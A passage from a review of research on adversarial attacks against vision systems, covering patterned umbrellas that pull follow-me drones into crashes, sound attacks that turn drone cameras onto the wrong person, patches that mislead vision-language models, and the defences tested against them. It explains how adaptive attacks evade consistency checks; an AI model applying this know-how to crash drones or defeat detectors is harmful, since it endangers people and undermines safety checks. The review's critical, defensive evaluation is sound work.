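where *f* is the focal length of the lens, also in pixels. Suppose *f* is 1,200 and a person 1.7 metres tall stands 12 metres away. The box is then 170 pixels high. If the person walks away until the distance is 15 metres, the box shrinks to 136 pixels, and the drone flies 3 metres forward to restore it.

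Now suppose the person stands still, but an adversarial pattern makes the tracker draw a box only half as high as the person. The box is 85 pixels high, just as if the person were 24 metres away, so the drone flies forward until it measures 170 pixels again. The box still covers only half the person, who must by then be 340 pixels high in the image. That happens at 1,200 × 1.7 / 340 = 6 metres, half the original distance. In general, if the box covers a fraction *k* of the person's height, the drone stops at

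d = k × d₀

where *d₀* is the distance at which it began following. To bring a drone from 12 metres to half a metre, the box has to shrink to about 4% of the person's height.

Xie and colleagues define their "shrink rate" as a ratio of bounding box areas, but they treat it as a ratio of lengths in their proof and conclude that a rate of 0.5 halves the distance. If the area halves, each side shrinks only to 71% of its length, so the drone in the example would stop at 8.5 metres instead of 6.

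The fraction *k* can also change during the approach, because the camera records the pattern in more detail as the drone gets closer. The drone keeps advancing as long as *k* is smaller than *d*/*d₀*, so a pattern that always halves the box brings it only to half of *d₀*. To cause a crash, a pattern has to shrink the box more and more as the drone approaches, and showing that it does requires a closed-loop test.

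For this purpose, an attacker needs the tracker to keep tracking the person but output a box that is too small. The box must also have a high confidence score, because the flight software ignores boxes with low scores. If the tracker loses the person, the drone stops following, and the operator can select the person again.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) used printed patterns to steer a very small drone that was following a person. They attached the patterns to a second drone and flew it in front of the first. The first drone's network estimated the person's position directly from images of only 160 by 96 pixels. The patterns shifted that estimate to a position the attackers had chosen, which drew the drone away from the person. This was a white-box attack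 under favourable conditions, because the researchers had access to the network and computed the patterns partly on 2,116 images from flights in their own laboratory.

### A pattern on an umbrella

Xie and colleagues chose an umbrella because it is large and nearly flat, and a person can fold it, carry it and point it upwards. They computed patterns for four trackers, using an objective that rewards a small box on the umbrella and a high confidence score, averaged over many angles and lighting conditions. The full method also simulates the drone's approach by rendering the umbrella at decreasing distances, and computes one pattern that shrinks the box at all of them.

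They first tested the patterns digitally, on drone videos of four people in six places. Their score is the share of frames in which the box was small enough and the tracker confident enough, averaged over a range of strict and lenient limits. It is useful for comparing patterns but is not the chance of bringing down a drone. As a simple alternative, they put a photograph of the person on the umbrella:

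| Image on the umbrella | Same people and places | New place | New person | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the person | 36.0% | 27.3% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Pattern without simulated approach | 33.9% | – | – | – |
| Pattern with simulated approach | 53.6% | 61.8% | 56.6% | 34.0% |

Hartnett and colleagues' standard is that a pattern must beat something simpler. The version without the simulated approach fails it, since it did slightly worse than the photograph. The full method did better in every condition, and its advantage was proportionally largest for people who were not used to compute the pattern. The pattern also scored higher in new places than in familiar ones, probably only because some of the test videos were easier. Each column covers just six or seven videos.

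The umbrella has to face the camera fairly directly. In simulation, the effect held when the umbrella pointed up to about 10 degrees away from the camera, but had weakened greatly by 30 degrees. Phone videos of the printed umbrellas suggest that the patterns work at up to 20 metres, and perhaps at 30 or 40. Consumer drones can follow a person from about 20 metres away at most.

### A drone carried by hand

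For the white-box tests of the whole loop, Xie and colleagues built their own drone but did not fly it. An experimenter carried it towards the umbrella until the box returned to its original size, the point at which a flying drone should stop. They repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. The person and place in these tests also appeared in the videos used to compute the patterns.

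The researchers counted how often the drone came within nine metres, six metres and half a metre of the umbrella. A net gun has a range of nine metres, an earlier attack that shines light into a drone's cameras has a range of six, and a person can hit the drone at half a metre. With the full method, which they tried on two trackers, the drone reached all three distances in every trial. Without the simulated approach, it never came within half a metre with any of the four trackers.

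The results for 9 metres mean little, because some trials began closer than that. If the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven were within 9 metres before anyone opened the umbrella. The half-metre result is much more informative because it shows that the box kept shrinking throughout the approach. But seven successes in seven trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%.

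Carrying the drone also leaves out much of what happens in flight. A flying drone tilts when it accelerates, which changes the camera's view, and its motors and the wind shake the picture. These effects might disrupt the attack, but a fast drone may also overshoot the point where it should stop, which would help an attacker who wants a collision.

### Ten flights with each commercial drone

Xie and colleagues then flew three consumer drones whose tracking software they could not inspect, so these were black-box tests. They made ten flights with each. The Mini 4 Pro, made by the Chinese manufacturer DJI, started 12 metres from the person. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are much lighter and follow at about 2 metres, a distance fixed at the factory. The researchers counted a flight as a crash if the drone came within half a metre. The last column gives the range of true success rates compatible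 with each result at the usual 95% level:

| Drone | Outcome | Flights | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | Within 9 m | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | Within 6 m | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | Crash | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| DJI Neo | Crash | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| HoverAir X1 | Crash | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |

These ranges are wide, and they assume that the flights were independent. Ten flights with the same drone and the same umbrella probably provide less evidence than ten independent flights would. We cannot tell from these results whether the HoverAir is easier to crash than the Neo, but they do show that the attack can work on products that the researchers had no access to when they computed the pattern. Few of the experiments with clothing or car roofs attempted this.

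The 9-metre result also required only a modest error. The box has to shrink to 75% of its proper height to bring a drone from 12 metres to 9, but to 25% to cause a crash from 2 metres. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) reported that all three drones came close enough for capture or a crash. Each did so in at least one flight, but the Mini 4 Pro stayed out of net range in four out of ten flights.

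There is good evidence that the pattern on the umbrella caused the drones to approach. An ordinary umbrella could in principle have a similar effect. If the tracker drew its box around an umbrella that appeared 1 metre high instead of around a person 1.7 metres tall, a drone 12 metres away would approach to about 7 metres. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. If the Mini 4 Pro faced the black umbrella ten times and the pattern made no difference, the chance of all six successes falling among the patterned flights would be about 1 in 185. A recording of the controller's screen shows the tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the pattern while the drone flies towards it.

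However, only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these products, and its pattern came from the version without the simulated approach. The commercial flights therefore provide no evidence for the full method, which had brought the hand-carried drone within half a metre. In digital tests of transfer between the four known trackers, patterns from the full method scored 4.0% on average and those from the simpler version 13.1%. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern that pulls a known tracker ever closer tends to depend on that tracker's peculiarities. An attacker who cannot inspect the drone's software may therefore have to use the simpler version, which has a weaker pull.

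The researchers suspect that the two light drones crashed because they lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro makes on its tracker's output. DroneXL adds that the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it couldn't check the camera's output against another sensor. Both explanations are plausible, but the light drones also started six times closer than the Mini 4 Pro, so the experiment can't separate the effect of design from that of distance.

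### Comparing the tracker with other evidence

A consistency check tests whether the tracker's box agrees with other evidence about the same object. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks against their attack. PercepGuard uses a network that predicts an object's class from the shape and movement of its last ten boxes, and raises an alarm if the prediction is not "pedestrian". VOGUES compares the tracker's box with one from a separate object detector and checks whether the person's limbs move like a human's.

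The researchers then computed new patterns with each check in mind, which makes this an adaptive attack. The table gives the share of cases in which each check raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers:

| Check | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

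PercepGuard was almost useless against the adaptive attack. VOGUES raised an alarm in about half of cases, but it did so even more often when someone opened an ordinary umbrella. An operator would have to either accept frequent alarms whenever it rains or relax the check until the attack also passes. With one tracker, however, the adaptive attack set off slightly more alarms than the ordinary umbrella did (77.9% against 75.6%).

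The attack lost little effectiveness when its patterns were designed to evade the checks. The average digital score was 53.6% without any constraint, 57.3% for patterns designed to evade PercepGuard, and 48.0% for those designed to evade VOGUES.

The test may not have been quite fair to VOGUES. Its designers built it for software that tracks many objects at once and had not released the part that judges body movement, so Xie and colleagues adapted the rest and trained a replacement on videos of human actions. The original might distinguish an umbrella from an attack more reliably.

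The remaining check, VisionGuard, compares the drone's speed with a prediction from its recent movement. In a flight simulator, the attack set off no alarm at any setting tested, even settings where normal following set off alarms. This is probably because the box shrinks smoothly, so the drone accelerates much as it would behind a person walking away. This test used only one attack and two normal flights, each about 13 seconds long.

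All these results come from stored video or simulation, and they assume an attacker who knows both the tracker and the check. The umbrella that worked on the commercial drones was not designed to evade any check. A secret check could therefore still help a manufacturer, at least until someone buys the drone and reverse-engineers its software.

Drones could also use evidence other than the target's appearance. DroneXL suggests requiring agreement from depth sensors or satellite positioning before the drone acts on the camera alone. The viewing angle can also be used to estimate distance. On flat ground, a drone 3 metres up that looks down at someone's feet at 30 degrees is 3 / sin 30° = 6 metres from them, whatever the size of the box. Hills and errors in the measured height would make this estimate rough, but it might be enough to stop a drone that has come to half its intended distance.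 None of the three checks in the experiment used such a measurement.

Changing the tracker itself to resist attacks is harder than changing a detector, for which researchers have developed many more defences. Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training or mathematically guaranteed defence for single-object trackers. They mention one method that removes alterations from each frame, but consider it too slow for a drone, which is more likely to lose its target if it processes fewer frames.

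### Turning the camera with sound

Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady while the aircraft tilts. The mount relies on a gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation through the movement of a tiny vibrating mass. Sound at certain pitches shakes that mass much as a real rotation would. The motors then correct for a rotation that never took place, which turns the camera.

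Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, used this effect to make a tracker switch from one person to another. The attack continuously adjusts the sound so that the false corrections add up in one direction. This shifts the whole picture sideways, and a second person may appear where the tracker expected the first. Wang and colleagues caused a similar swap of track numbers by braking suddenly while walking, but here the camera makes the sudden movement.

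A rough calculation shows why the shift is large enough. On one of the two mounts that Li and colleagues measured, the sound could turn the camera at up to 2.35 radians a second, or about 135 degrees. With 30 frames a second and people 10 metres away, the scene shifts between frames by the equivalent of

2.35 × 10 / 30 ≈ 0.8 metres

The two people in the simulations stood 1 to 2 metres apart, so two frames could be enough to shift one into the other's place. At 60 frames a second the shift per frame is half as large, and the attack worked less well at that rate.

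Li and colleagues simulated the attack in 108 trials for each combination of five trackers and two camera mounts, with pedestrians and cars in several settings. The attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of trials. The tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% and lost both targets in 18.6%. The switching rate varied from 55.6% to 97.2%. Without an attack, four of the trackers never failed. In strong gusts of wind, the older tracker SORT lost its target in 75% of trials but never switched to the wrong person, so a lost target is weak evidence of an attack on that tracker.

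Trackers that compare appearance switched targets more often than the two that rely on movement alone, even though the targets wore different colours. Li and colleagues suggest that such a tracker recognises the second person as a clear object and locks on, whereas a simpler one would lose track altogether. Comparing appearance helps a tracker recover from ordinary errors, but it may therefore also help an attacker choose the tracker's new target.

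The simulated attacker had an advantage because the software that planned the sound contained a model of the same tracker the drone was running. The attack was much less successful when the planning used a tracker that works by movement and the drone used one that works by appearance, or the reverse.

The physical tests had an overall success rate of 95.5%, counting both switched and lost targets. That figure combines three very different set-ups:

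| Set-up | Trials | Target switched | Switched or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a bench, device attached to the mount | 50 | 78% | 98% |
| On a bench, loudspeaker about 10 cm away | 50 | 84% | 96% |
| Hovering drone, device attached to the mount | 10 | 60% | 80% |

Only ten of the 110 trials involved a drone in the air. Eight of those succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate between 44% and 97%. The drone hovered about 5 metres up and ran its manufacturer's tracker, which Li and colleagues could not inspect. The test shows that sound can move the tracking box to the wrong person during flight, but it did not measure how reliably the drone would then fly after that person. The conference's reviewers caution in a note published with the paper that the flights tested few targets, in controlled scenes, with sound produced at close range.

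The main scenario requires the attacker to fix a device to the drone before it takes off. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker could do this by posing as a maintenance technician. The attacker also needs an identical camera mount to study beforehand, equipment that locates the drone and both people during the attack, and an accomplice or bystander within a few metres of the target. Someone with that much access to a police drone could disable it in simpler ways, but this attack keeps the drone flying, and its operator may not notice that it has switched targets.

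Li and colleagues conclude from the loudspeaker tests that an attacker does not need physical access. But keeping a loudspeaker 10 centimetres from a flying drone is hardly more practical than attaching a device to it. Sound from a small source loses about 40 decibels between 10 centimetres and 10 metres, so the same effect at 10 metres would take about 10,000 times the power. Air also absorbs high-pitched sound, which weakens it further. The researchers cite earlier acoustic attacks at up to 7.6 metres and suggest that special emitters or lasers might reach beyond 100 metres, but they did not test either on a drone.

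Sound can also blur a picture without turning the camera very far. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 attack called Poltergeist, which aimed ultrasound at the sensors that stabilise a camera's image. The attack made detectors fail in nearly all trials, but ultrasound weakens quickly in air, and the attack worked only at short range.

Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues, mostly at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tried lower pitches because these carry further. They bolted a webcam to a loudspeaker, pointed it at a monitor that showed 100 photographs, and ran the detector YOLO11 on the video. At the most effective pitches, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence by just over 7%. This small effect is hard to interpret because their "detection rate" is the share of the detector's boxes that scored at least 0.5,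 so an object with no box would not lower it.

They nevertheless call the attack a significant threat to real systems. The experiment does not support this, since the loudspeaker touched the camera and they took no measurements at a distance. Sound currently looks like a minor risk for fixed surveillance cameras, which usually have no motorised mount to exploit.

### Police drones and stalkers' drones

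Xie and colleagues present their umbrella as both a threat and a form of protection. A suspect could use it to capture or crash a police drone, and a smuggler could do the same to a border patrol drone. Someone being stalked with a drone could bring it down and perhaps identify its pilot from the flight records. Alfred Chen, who led the research, called the discovery a "double-edged sword" in Magill's (2026) *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*. That title is misleading, because the ordinary umbrella most people own had no effect in the tests.

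The evidence fits the stalking case better than the police case, because a stalker is likely to use a consumer drone like those in the tests and to fly it close by. But the victim would need to have the right umbrella at hand, and the attack does nothing if the stalker steers manually. If the drone hovers 2 metres away, the victim could already reach it with a broom. The attack also draws spinning propellers towards the person holding the umbrella, and some of the reported collisions happened at high speed.

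Police drones often film from much further away. Xie and colleagues mention a police model with a zoom lens that makes number plates legible from about 250 metres. The box would have to shrink to less than 4% of its proper height to bring that drone within net range, and the drone might respond to a smaller box by zooming in instead of flying closer. The suspect would also have to notice the drone to point the umbrella at it.

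A police pilot may be watching the video too, and could take over when the drone flies at a suspect for no apparent reason. In Xie and colleagues' survey of how conspicuous the umbrella looks to the public, only ten of 200 people picked it as the most suspicious of nine designs. The survey did not test whether a pilot would notice the drone's unexpected approach.

Shaoyuan Xie, the lead researcher, said in UC Irvine's announcement (2026) that if seizing control of these drones is so easy, their use in public and in law enforcement "should be reconsidered". Tests on three consumer models cannot settle whether police should reconsider using drones with different cameras, sensors and software. But the results give police forces good reason to ask suppliers for closed-loop flight tests before relying on automatic following, especially if one pilot will supervise several drones.

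The manufacturers have said little in public. Li and colleagues informed the maker of the drone they used in their sound experiments and, at its request, left its name out of their paper. Xie and colleagues reported their findings to DJI and HoverAir before publication. DroneXL asked DJI for comment but had received no answer when its article appeared. DroneXL doubts that a software update alone would solve the problem, because the drone works as its designers intended and the fault is that it relies on a single camera.

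DJI later confirmed to the news site Military.com that it had received the findings, according to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026). It declined to discuss the uses the researchers describe, saying its products are not for military purposes. In the same statement, DJI listed public safety among the civilian uses it makes drones for.

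## Tests of defences for detectors

Some defences retrain the object detector on attacked images, and some find the adversarial pattern and paint over it. Others guarantee detection despite any patch up to a stated size, or check the result against another sensor or model. A useful defence has to leave ordinary detection intact and keep up with the video. It also has to withstand adaptive attacks, because someone who can copy the defence can design a pattern against it.

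Most of these studies report average precision on a 100-point scale. These scores can be used to compare detectors on the same pictures, but a score of 60 doesn't mean that a detector finds 60% of people.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training repeats two steps. The program changes a training image in the way that most increases the detector's error, then adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the error on that changed image. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

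E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where *x* is an image, *y* the correct boxes, δ the change to the image and *L* the error. The maximum is over all changes δ that the trainer allows, so the trainer's choice of allowed changes decides what the detector learns to resist. Wei and colleagues trained and tested theirs on much the same patches.

Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, wanted a detector that also resists patterned clothing it has never seen. Larger patches in training made the detector worse, perhaps because they destroyed too much of the picture of the person. The method therefore combines a small, strong change with a faint one everywhere:

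1. The program picks a random place for a square patch inside an object's box. For a person 96 pixels wide and 224 high, the patch is about 69 pixels wide. Half of the objects get no patch, so the detector keeps practising on ordinary ones.
2. It divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, where changes affect the error most.
3. It changes those squares by up to a quarter of the brightness range, and every pixel in the image by up to 4 of 255 levels.
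4. It uses a single gradient calculation to update both the weights and the attack.

The last step keeps the amount of computation manageable. *IPG* (2025) says that computing a new patch at every training step is impractical for object detection because there are so many places to put one. According to the appendix of *PBCAT*, one earlier method for classifiers would need *n* × *k* × (1 + *t*) passes through the network per step, for *n* objects, *k* rounds of improvement and *t* candidate positions. With five people, ten rounds and four positions, that makes 250 passes instead of one. Training a Faster R-CNN detector with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with faint changes alone.

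The table gives average precision for finding people. Each attack was adaptive, since the researchers computed it on the detector it was meant to fool. The clothing was digital, worn by a simulated person in front of real backgrounds.

| Training | No attack | Patch of Thys and colleagues | All-over pattern of 2022 | AdvCaT camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
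| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

A detector trained with PBCAT loses less than one point on ordinary photographs and partly withstands clothing attacks, which otherwise defeat it almost completely. The training needs both parts of its attack, the square patches and the faint changes. A detector trained on square patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch, no better than one with ordinary training, and below 2 against both kinds of clothing. Adding the faint changes raised the score to 72.8 against the patch and to about 20 to 25 against the clothing. Selecting the squares by gradient produced the rest of the improvement.

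The gains varied more on other detectors. FCOS scored only 26.0 against AdvCaT, and the transformer-based DN-DETR scored only 16.8 against the all-over pattern. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO, which many surveillance cameras run. Their method starts from a network that has already been adversarially trained on a large image collection, and no such network was available for YOLO.

### Finding the pattern and covering it

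Another way to defend a detector is to clean the picture first. A program finds regions that resemble an adversarial pattern, fills them with black or grey, and passes the result to an unchanged detector. The programs differ mainly in how they find these regions. LGS looks for sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi looks for dense, irregular detail. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches. NutNet uses a network trained to redraw blocks of ordinary pictures, and masks any block the network redraws badly.

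In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (ICCV 2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared nine defences against adversarial patches under the same conditions. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and pasted each onto 1,000 photographs. Against patches meant to hide people, 11 undefended detectors had an average score of 30.7. NutNet raised it to 76.5, PAD to 76.1 and NAPGuard to 75.9, while the other six defences reached between 56.2 and 71.6. On photographs without a patch, the undefended average was 92.7, according to the paper's supplement. NAPGuard left that average unchanged, while PAD lowered it to 91.4 and NutNet to 89.4.

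Patches that look like ordinary pictures of dogs were harder to remove. SAC barely changed the detectors' scores against them, and even PAD, the best defence, added only 10 to 13 points. These patches also did less damage, as undefended detectors still scored above 70. Zheng and colleagues suggest that defences miss them because they differ statistically from the patches used in training, and retraining three defences on a more varied collection improved the results.

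Some of the defences also work against false detections. On all six detectors tested, NutNet and PAD eliminated the false "person" boxes caused by one printed-style patch. Adyolo, which adds a "patch" class to a YOLO detector, made the problem slightly worse on five of them because it also labelled the patch as a person.

Zheng and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who knew the detector but not the defence. Li and colleagues tested several of the same defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the defence as well as the detector. Comparing the two studies shows how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN. The first two columns of scores come from Zheng and colleagues and the last two from Li and colleagues.

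| Defence | No attack | Patch, attacker unaware of defence | Patch, adaptive | All-over clothing, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 46.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| SAC | 96.9 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 93.5 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| Adyolo | 96.9 | 72.8 | 39.0 | 0.5 |
| LGS | 92.8 | 80.6 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| NAPGuard | 96.9 | 85.8 | 47.0 | 0.4 |

The studies used different photographs and patches, and even the undefended scores differ by nine points, so small gaps between scores mean little. But the three defences that looked best against an unaware attacker lost between 34 and 56 points against one who knew about them. LGS then scored below the undefended detector. An attacker can get past LGS by making the pattern smoother, which removes the sharp contrasts that LGS detects.

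Jedi held up better. Zheng and colleagues plausibly explain that it looks for dense detail, which most effective patches need, so a patch that evades Jedi also loses much of its power. The studies disagree about SAC, which Zheng and colleagues found easy to bypass. Zheng and colleagues rate PAD as the hardest defence to attack, because it relies on a large image-segmentation model through which the attacker can't calculate a gradient. PAD may only seem hard to attack because nobody has found the right method yet.

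Li and colleagues tested ten defences that do not use adversarial training, and none scored above 6 against clothing. One likely reason is that when a program covers a pattern stretching from shoulders to ankles, it also covers the person.

### A guarantee against small patches

A certified defence lets researchers prove, for a given photograph, that no patch up to a stated size can hide a given object, even if the patch's designer knows the whole defence. The first for object detectors was DetectorGuard, from 2021. It uses a classifier with a similar guarantee to look for signs of objects, and raises an alert if the detector has drawn no box where the classifier finds them. With one detector, it raised false alerts on 5.2% of ordinary photographs in one collection. At that rate, a camera checked once a second would produce 187 false alerts an hour.

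*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) replaced the classifier with masks. It divides the picture with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and makes two copies for each line, one with each side hidden, for a total of 120 masked copies. It then runs an ordinary detector on the original and every copy, keeps every object found in any of them, and removes duplicates.

A small example shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose a person is 400 pixels high, with the head at row 100 and the feet at row 500, counting from the top. Without any patch, the detector still finds the person in two masked copies:

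- Mask A hides everything below row 200 and leaves the head and shoulders.
- Mask B hides everything above row 300 and leaves the hips and legs.

Now suppose an attacker adds a patch 90 pixels high anywhere in the picture. If its top edge is at row 200 or lower, mask A hides the whole patch. If its top edge is higher, its bottom edge is above row 290, so mask B hides the whole patch. Either way, one masked copy is identical to the one made without the patch, whatever the patch's colours, so the detector still finds the person in that copy.

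The same reasoning holds for any patch up to 100 pixels high, which is the distance between the edges of the two masks. If the person is 1.7 metres tall, 100 pixels correspond to 42.5 centimetres, just enough for the cardboard sheet that Thys and colleagues used.

The attacker could still try to get the surviving box deleted as a duplicate by creating another box on the unmasked picture. ObjectSeeker deletes the surviving box only if the other box covers more than 60% of it. The head and shoulders make up a quarter of the person's height, so if the boxes fit exactly, the remaining box covers more than 0.6 × 0.25 = 15% of the person. The system therefore still reports a person in roughly the right place, though the box may fit badly.

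ObjectSeeker's guarantee does not cover full-body patterned clothing, because a mask that hides the whole pattern leaves only the wearer's head visible, and the detector may not recognise a person from that. With the patterned hat that Zhou, Chan and colleagues added to their clothing, the mask must hide the head too. ObjectSeeker might still find the wearer, but nobody can prove in advance that it will.

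For real photographs, Xiang and colleagues calculated the share of objects with a guarantee against one square patch that fills 1% of the picture. In a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, such a patch is 144 pixels wide. They used two standard collections of photographs:

| Where the patch may be | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
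| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The last row is the relevant one for someone trying to hide from a camera, because that person wears the pattern. In that row, the guarantee covers fewer than one object in five. Many of the objects are small enough for the patch to cover completely, so the share could be higher for people close to a camera, who appear larger. With two patches of half the size, the guarantee covered 5.1% of objects in a sample of 200 photographs. On ordinary photographs, the defence lowered average precision by only about one point.

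Operators cannot calculate which people in live footage have the guarantee, because the calculation requires each object's true position. Defences with a guarantee can also perform worse on average than those without one. In Zheng and colleagues' test with one well-known attack on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker scored 69.2 and DetectorGuard 68.5, compared with 87.4 for NutNet. However, NutNet has no guaranteed minimum score under an adaptive attack, whereas objects certified under ObjectSeeker would stay detected.

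Several later certified methods protect classifiers instead of object detectors, so an operator would need to adapt them before they could protect a system that draws boxes around objects. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers classifiers that list several objects in one picture without locating them. *CertMask* (2025) reduces computation by using a more efficient set of masks, and leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues guarantee a warning about a harmful patch, including for some pictures that the classifier already gets wrong.

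### Asking a second model

Checking a detection against a second source helps only if the pattern doesn't fool both, and some clothing fools both visible-light and thermal cameras. Running several models on the same image costs less than adding a second sensor, but the models may share weaknesses.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, try to make shared weaknesses less likely by constantly changing the models. Their software, designed for self-driving cars, uses random numbers to generate a new set of detectors for every frame, and alters the input to each detector differently. Even an attacker who knows the whole design can't know which detectors will run next. The software keeps objects that only some of the detectors find, and uses how much the detectors disagree to separate attacked objects from ordinary false detections. Wu and colleagues report that it outperformed five other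 defences in tests that included physical patches and an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers.

Running ten detectors is slow, so AdROD has a faster mode that runs only one until a tracked object suddenly disappears, then starts the others. This suits a car approaching a stop sign, because the detector may find the sign before the patch takes effect. It suits a doorway camera less well, because someone already wearing the pattern when they come into view may never be tracked, so the other detectors wouldn't start.

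Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are a newer option for checking a detector's output. Like a human reviewer, such a model can't find people the detector missed if it checks only the detector's alarms. To find them, it has to examine pictures that raised no alarm, which takes far more computing.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested five compact vision-language models alongside six detectors. They computed a separate patch for each model and pasted it digitally onto photographs of one person. They counted only photographs in which the model still detected the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, so covering part of the body can't explain the failures. The table shows how often the patch succeeded and how often the model returned no box. In the remaining successes, the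 box was in the wrong place.

| Model | Type | Attack success rate | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% |
| YOLO-World | Detector that accepts text | 18.2% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% |

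Two of the vision-language models were nearly as easy to fool as the worse detectors. These two models begin each box with a special symbol, and a patch that suppresses this symbol removes the box. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text whether or not they can locate the person, so a patch can only shift the box.

Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because later software can't recognise the error. This is convincing for a drone that steers by the box but doubtful for an intrusion alarm, since a misplaced "person" box may still sound the alarm. The more serious problem for a second check is that a model which always returns a box might confirm every false alarm. Asking the model whether there is a person at all could avoid this, but Liang and colleagues asked only where the person was. Rephrasing that question, with the patch unchanged,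 raised the attack success rate against MiniCPM-V from 9.2% to as much as 42.7%.

Liang and colleagues also included photographs of people in shirts designed to fool older detectors. All 11 models detected at least 95% of the wearers, so an old pattern copied from a research paper may have no effect on a newer model. But no patch in the study had to fool two models at once, so the results don't show how often a pattern that hides someone from a camera's detector would also hide them from a vision-language model.

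An attacker could optimise a single attack against both models, as others have done for visible and infrared cameras. This may be easier if the attacker can guess which vision encoder the second model uses. The encoder is the part that turns a picture into numbers, and many models share the same one. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacked a known encoder with small digital changes and made a model describe a tank as an ambulance. The paper argues that such an attack will work on any system with that encoder. An operator who wants an independent check should therefore ask the supplier which encoder each model contains.

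Models that process infrared images can also be fooled. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a patch caused models that match images with text to mislabel people in infrared images as animals or objects. One person was labelled a zebra with 91.8% confidence, so high confidence doesn't show that an answer is safe. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead look for unusual combinations in a model's responses to many different prompts (*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Their method worked well on known attacks and kept much of its accuracy on new ones. They also tested it against adaptive attacks. The method checks for tampering but doesn't restore a missed detection.

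### Speed and tests with printed patterns

A camera that records 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds to process each one. The times in the table come from different computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Defence | Time per picture | Test with physical patterns |
|---|---|---|
| PBCAT | No extra time | Four existing videos of patterned clothing |
| SAC | 44 ms | Printed patches |
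| Adyolo | 62 ms | Printed patches |
| NutNet | 71 ms | Printed patches |
| NAPGuard | 459 ms | Printed patches |
| LGS | 832 ms | Printed patches |
| Jedi | 3.4 s | Printed patches |
| PAD | 32 s | Printed patches |
| ObjectSeeker | 40 ms with eight graphics cards | None |
| AdROD, ten detectors | 185 ms on a small onboard computer | Patches, for self-driving cars |

Adversarial training adds no delay because it changes only the detector's weights. The other defences can save time by skipping frames. At five frames a second, someone who crosses the view in ten seconds still appears in 50 frames, and the time limit rises to 200 milliseconds per frame. SAC, Adyolo, NutNet and AdROD would meet that limit for one camera. For 100 cameras at that rate, NutNet would need about 36 computers like the one in the test. Liang and colleagues report no speeds for the vision-language models, but these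 have 1.3 to 3.1 billion parameters, compared with 9.5 million in YOLO11s.

There is less physical evidence than readers may infer from the table. Zheng and colleagues used a phone to take 540 frames of 30 printed patches at distances of up to 9 metres. Defences that had done well in digital tests generally did well on these photographs too. PAD was an exception because it tended to mistake people for patches and cover them. All the defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, which is how a doorway camera is most likely to see somebody's chest. Zheng and colleagues left clothing to future work.

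The PBCAT test does include videos of people wearing adversarial clothing. The retrained detector found them in "most frames", but Li and colleagues give no count. The clothing was also designed before PBCAT existed, so this was not an adaptive attack. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually weaken in the physical world. This is generally reasonable, but the printed roof sheets on the side street lost almost none of their effect. A stronger test would be to compute a clothing pattern against the PBCAT detector, print it, and film people wearing it as they walk past a camera.

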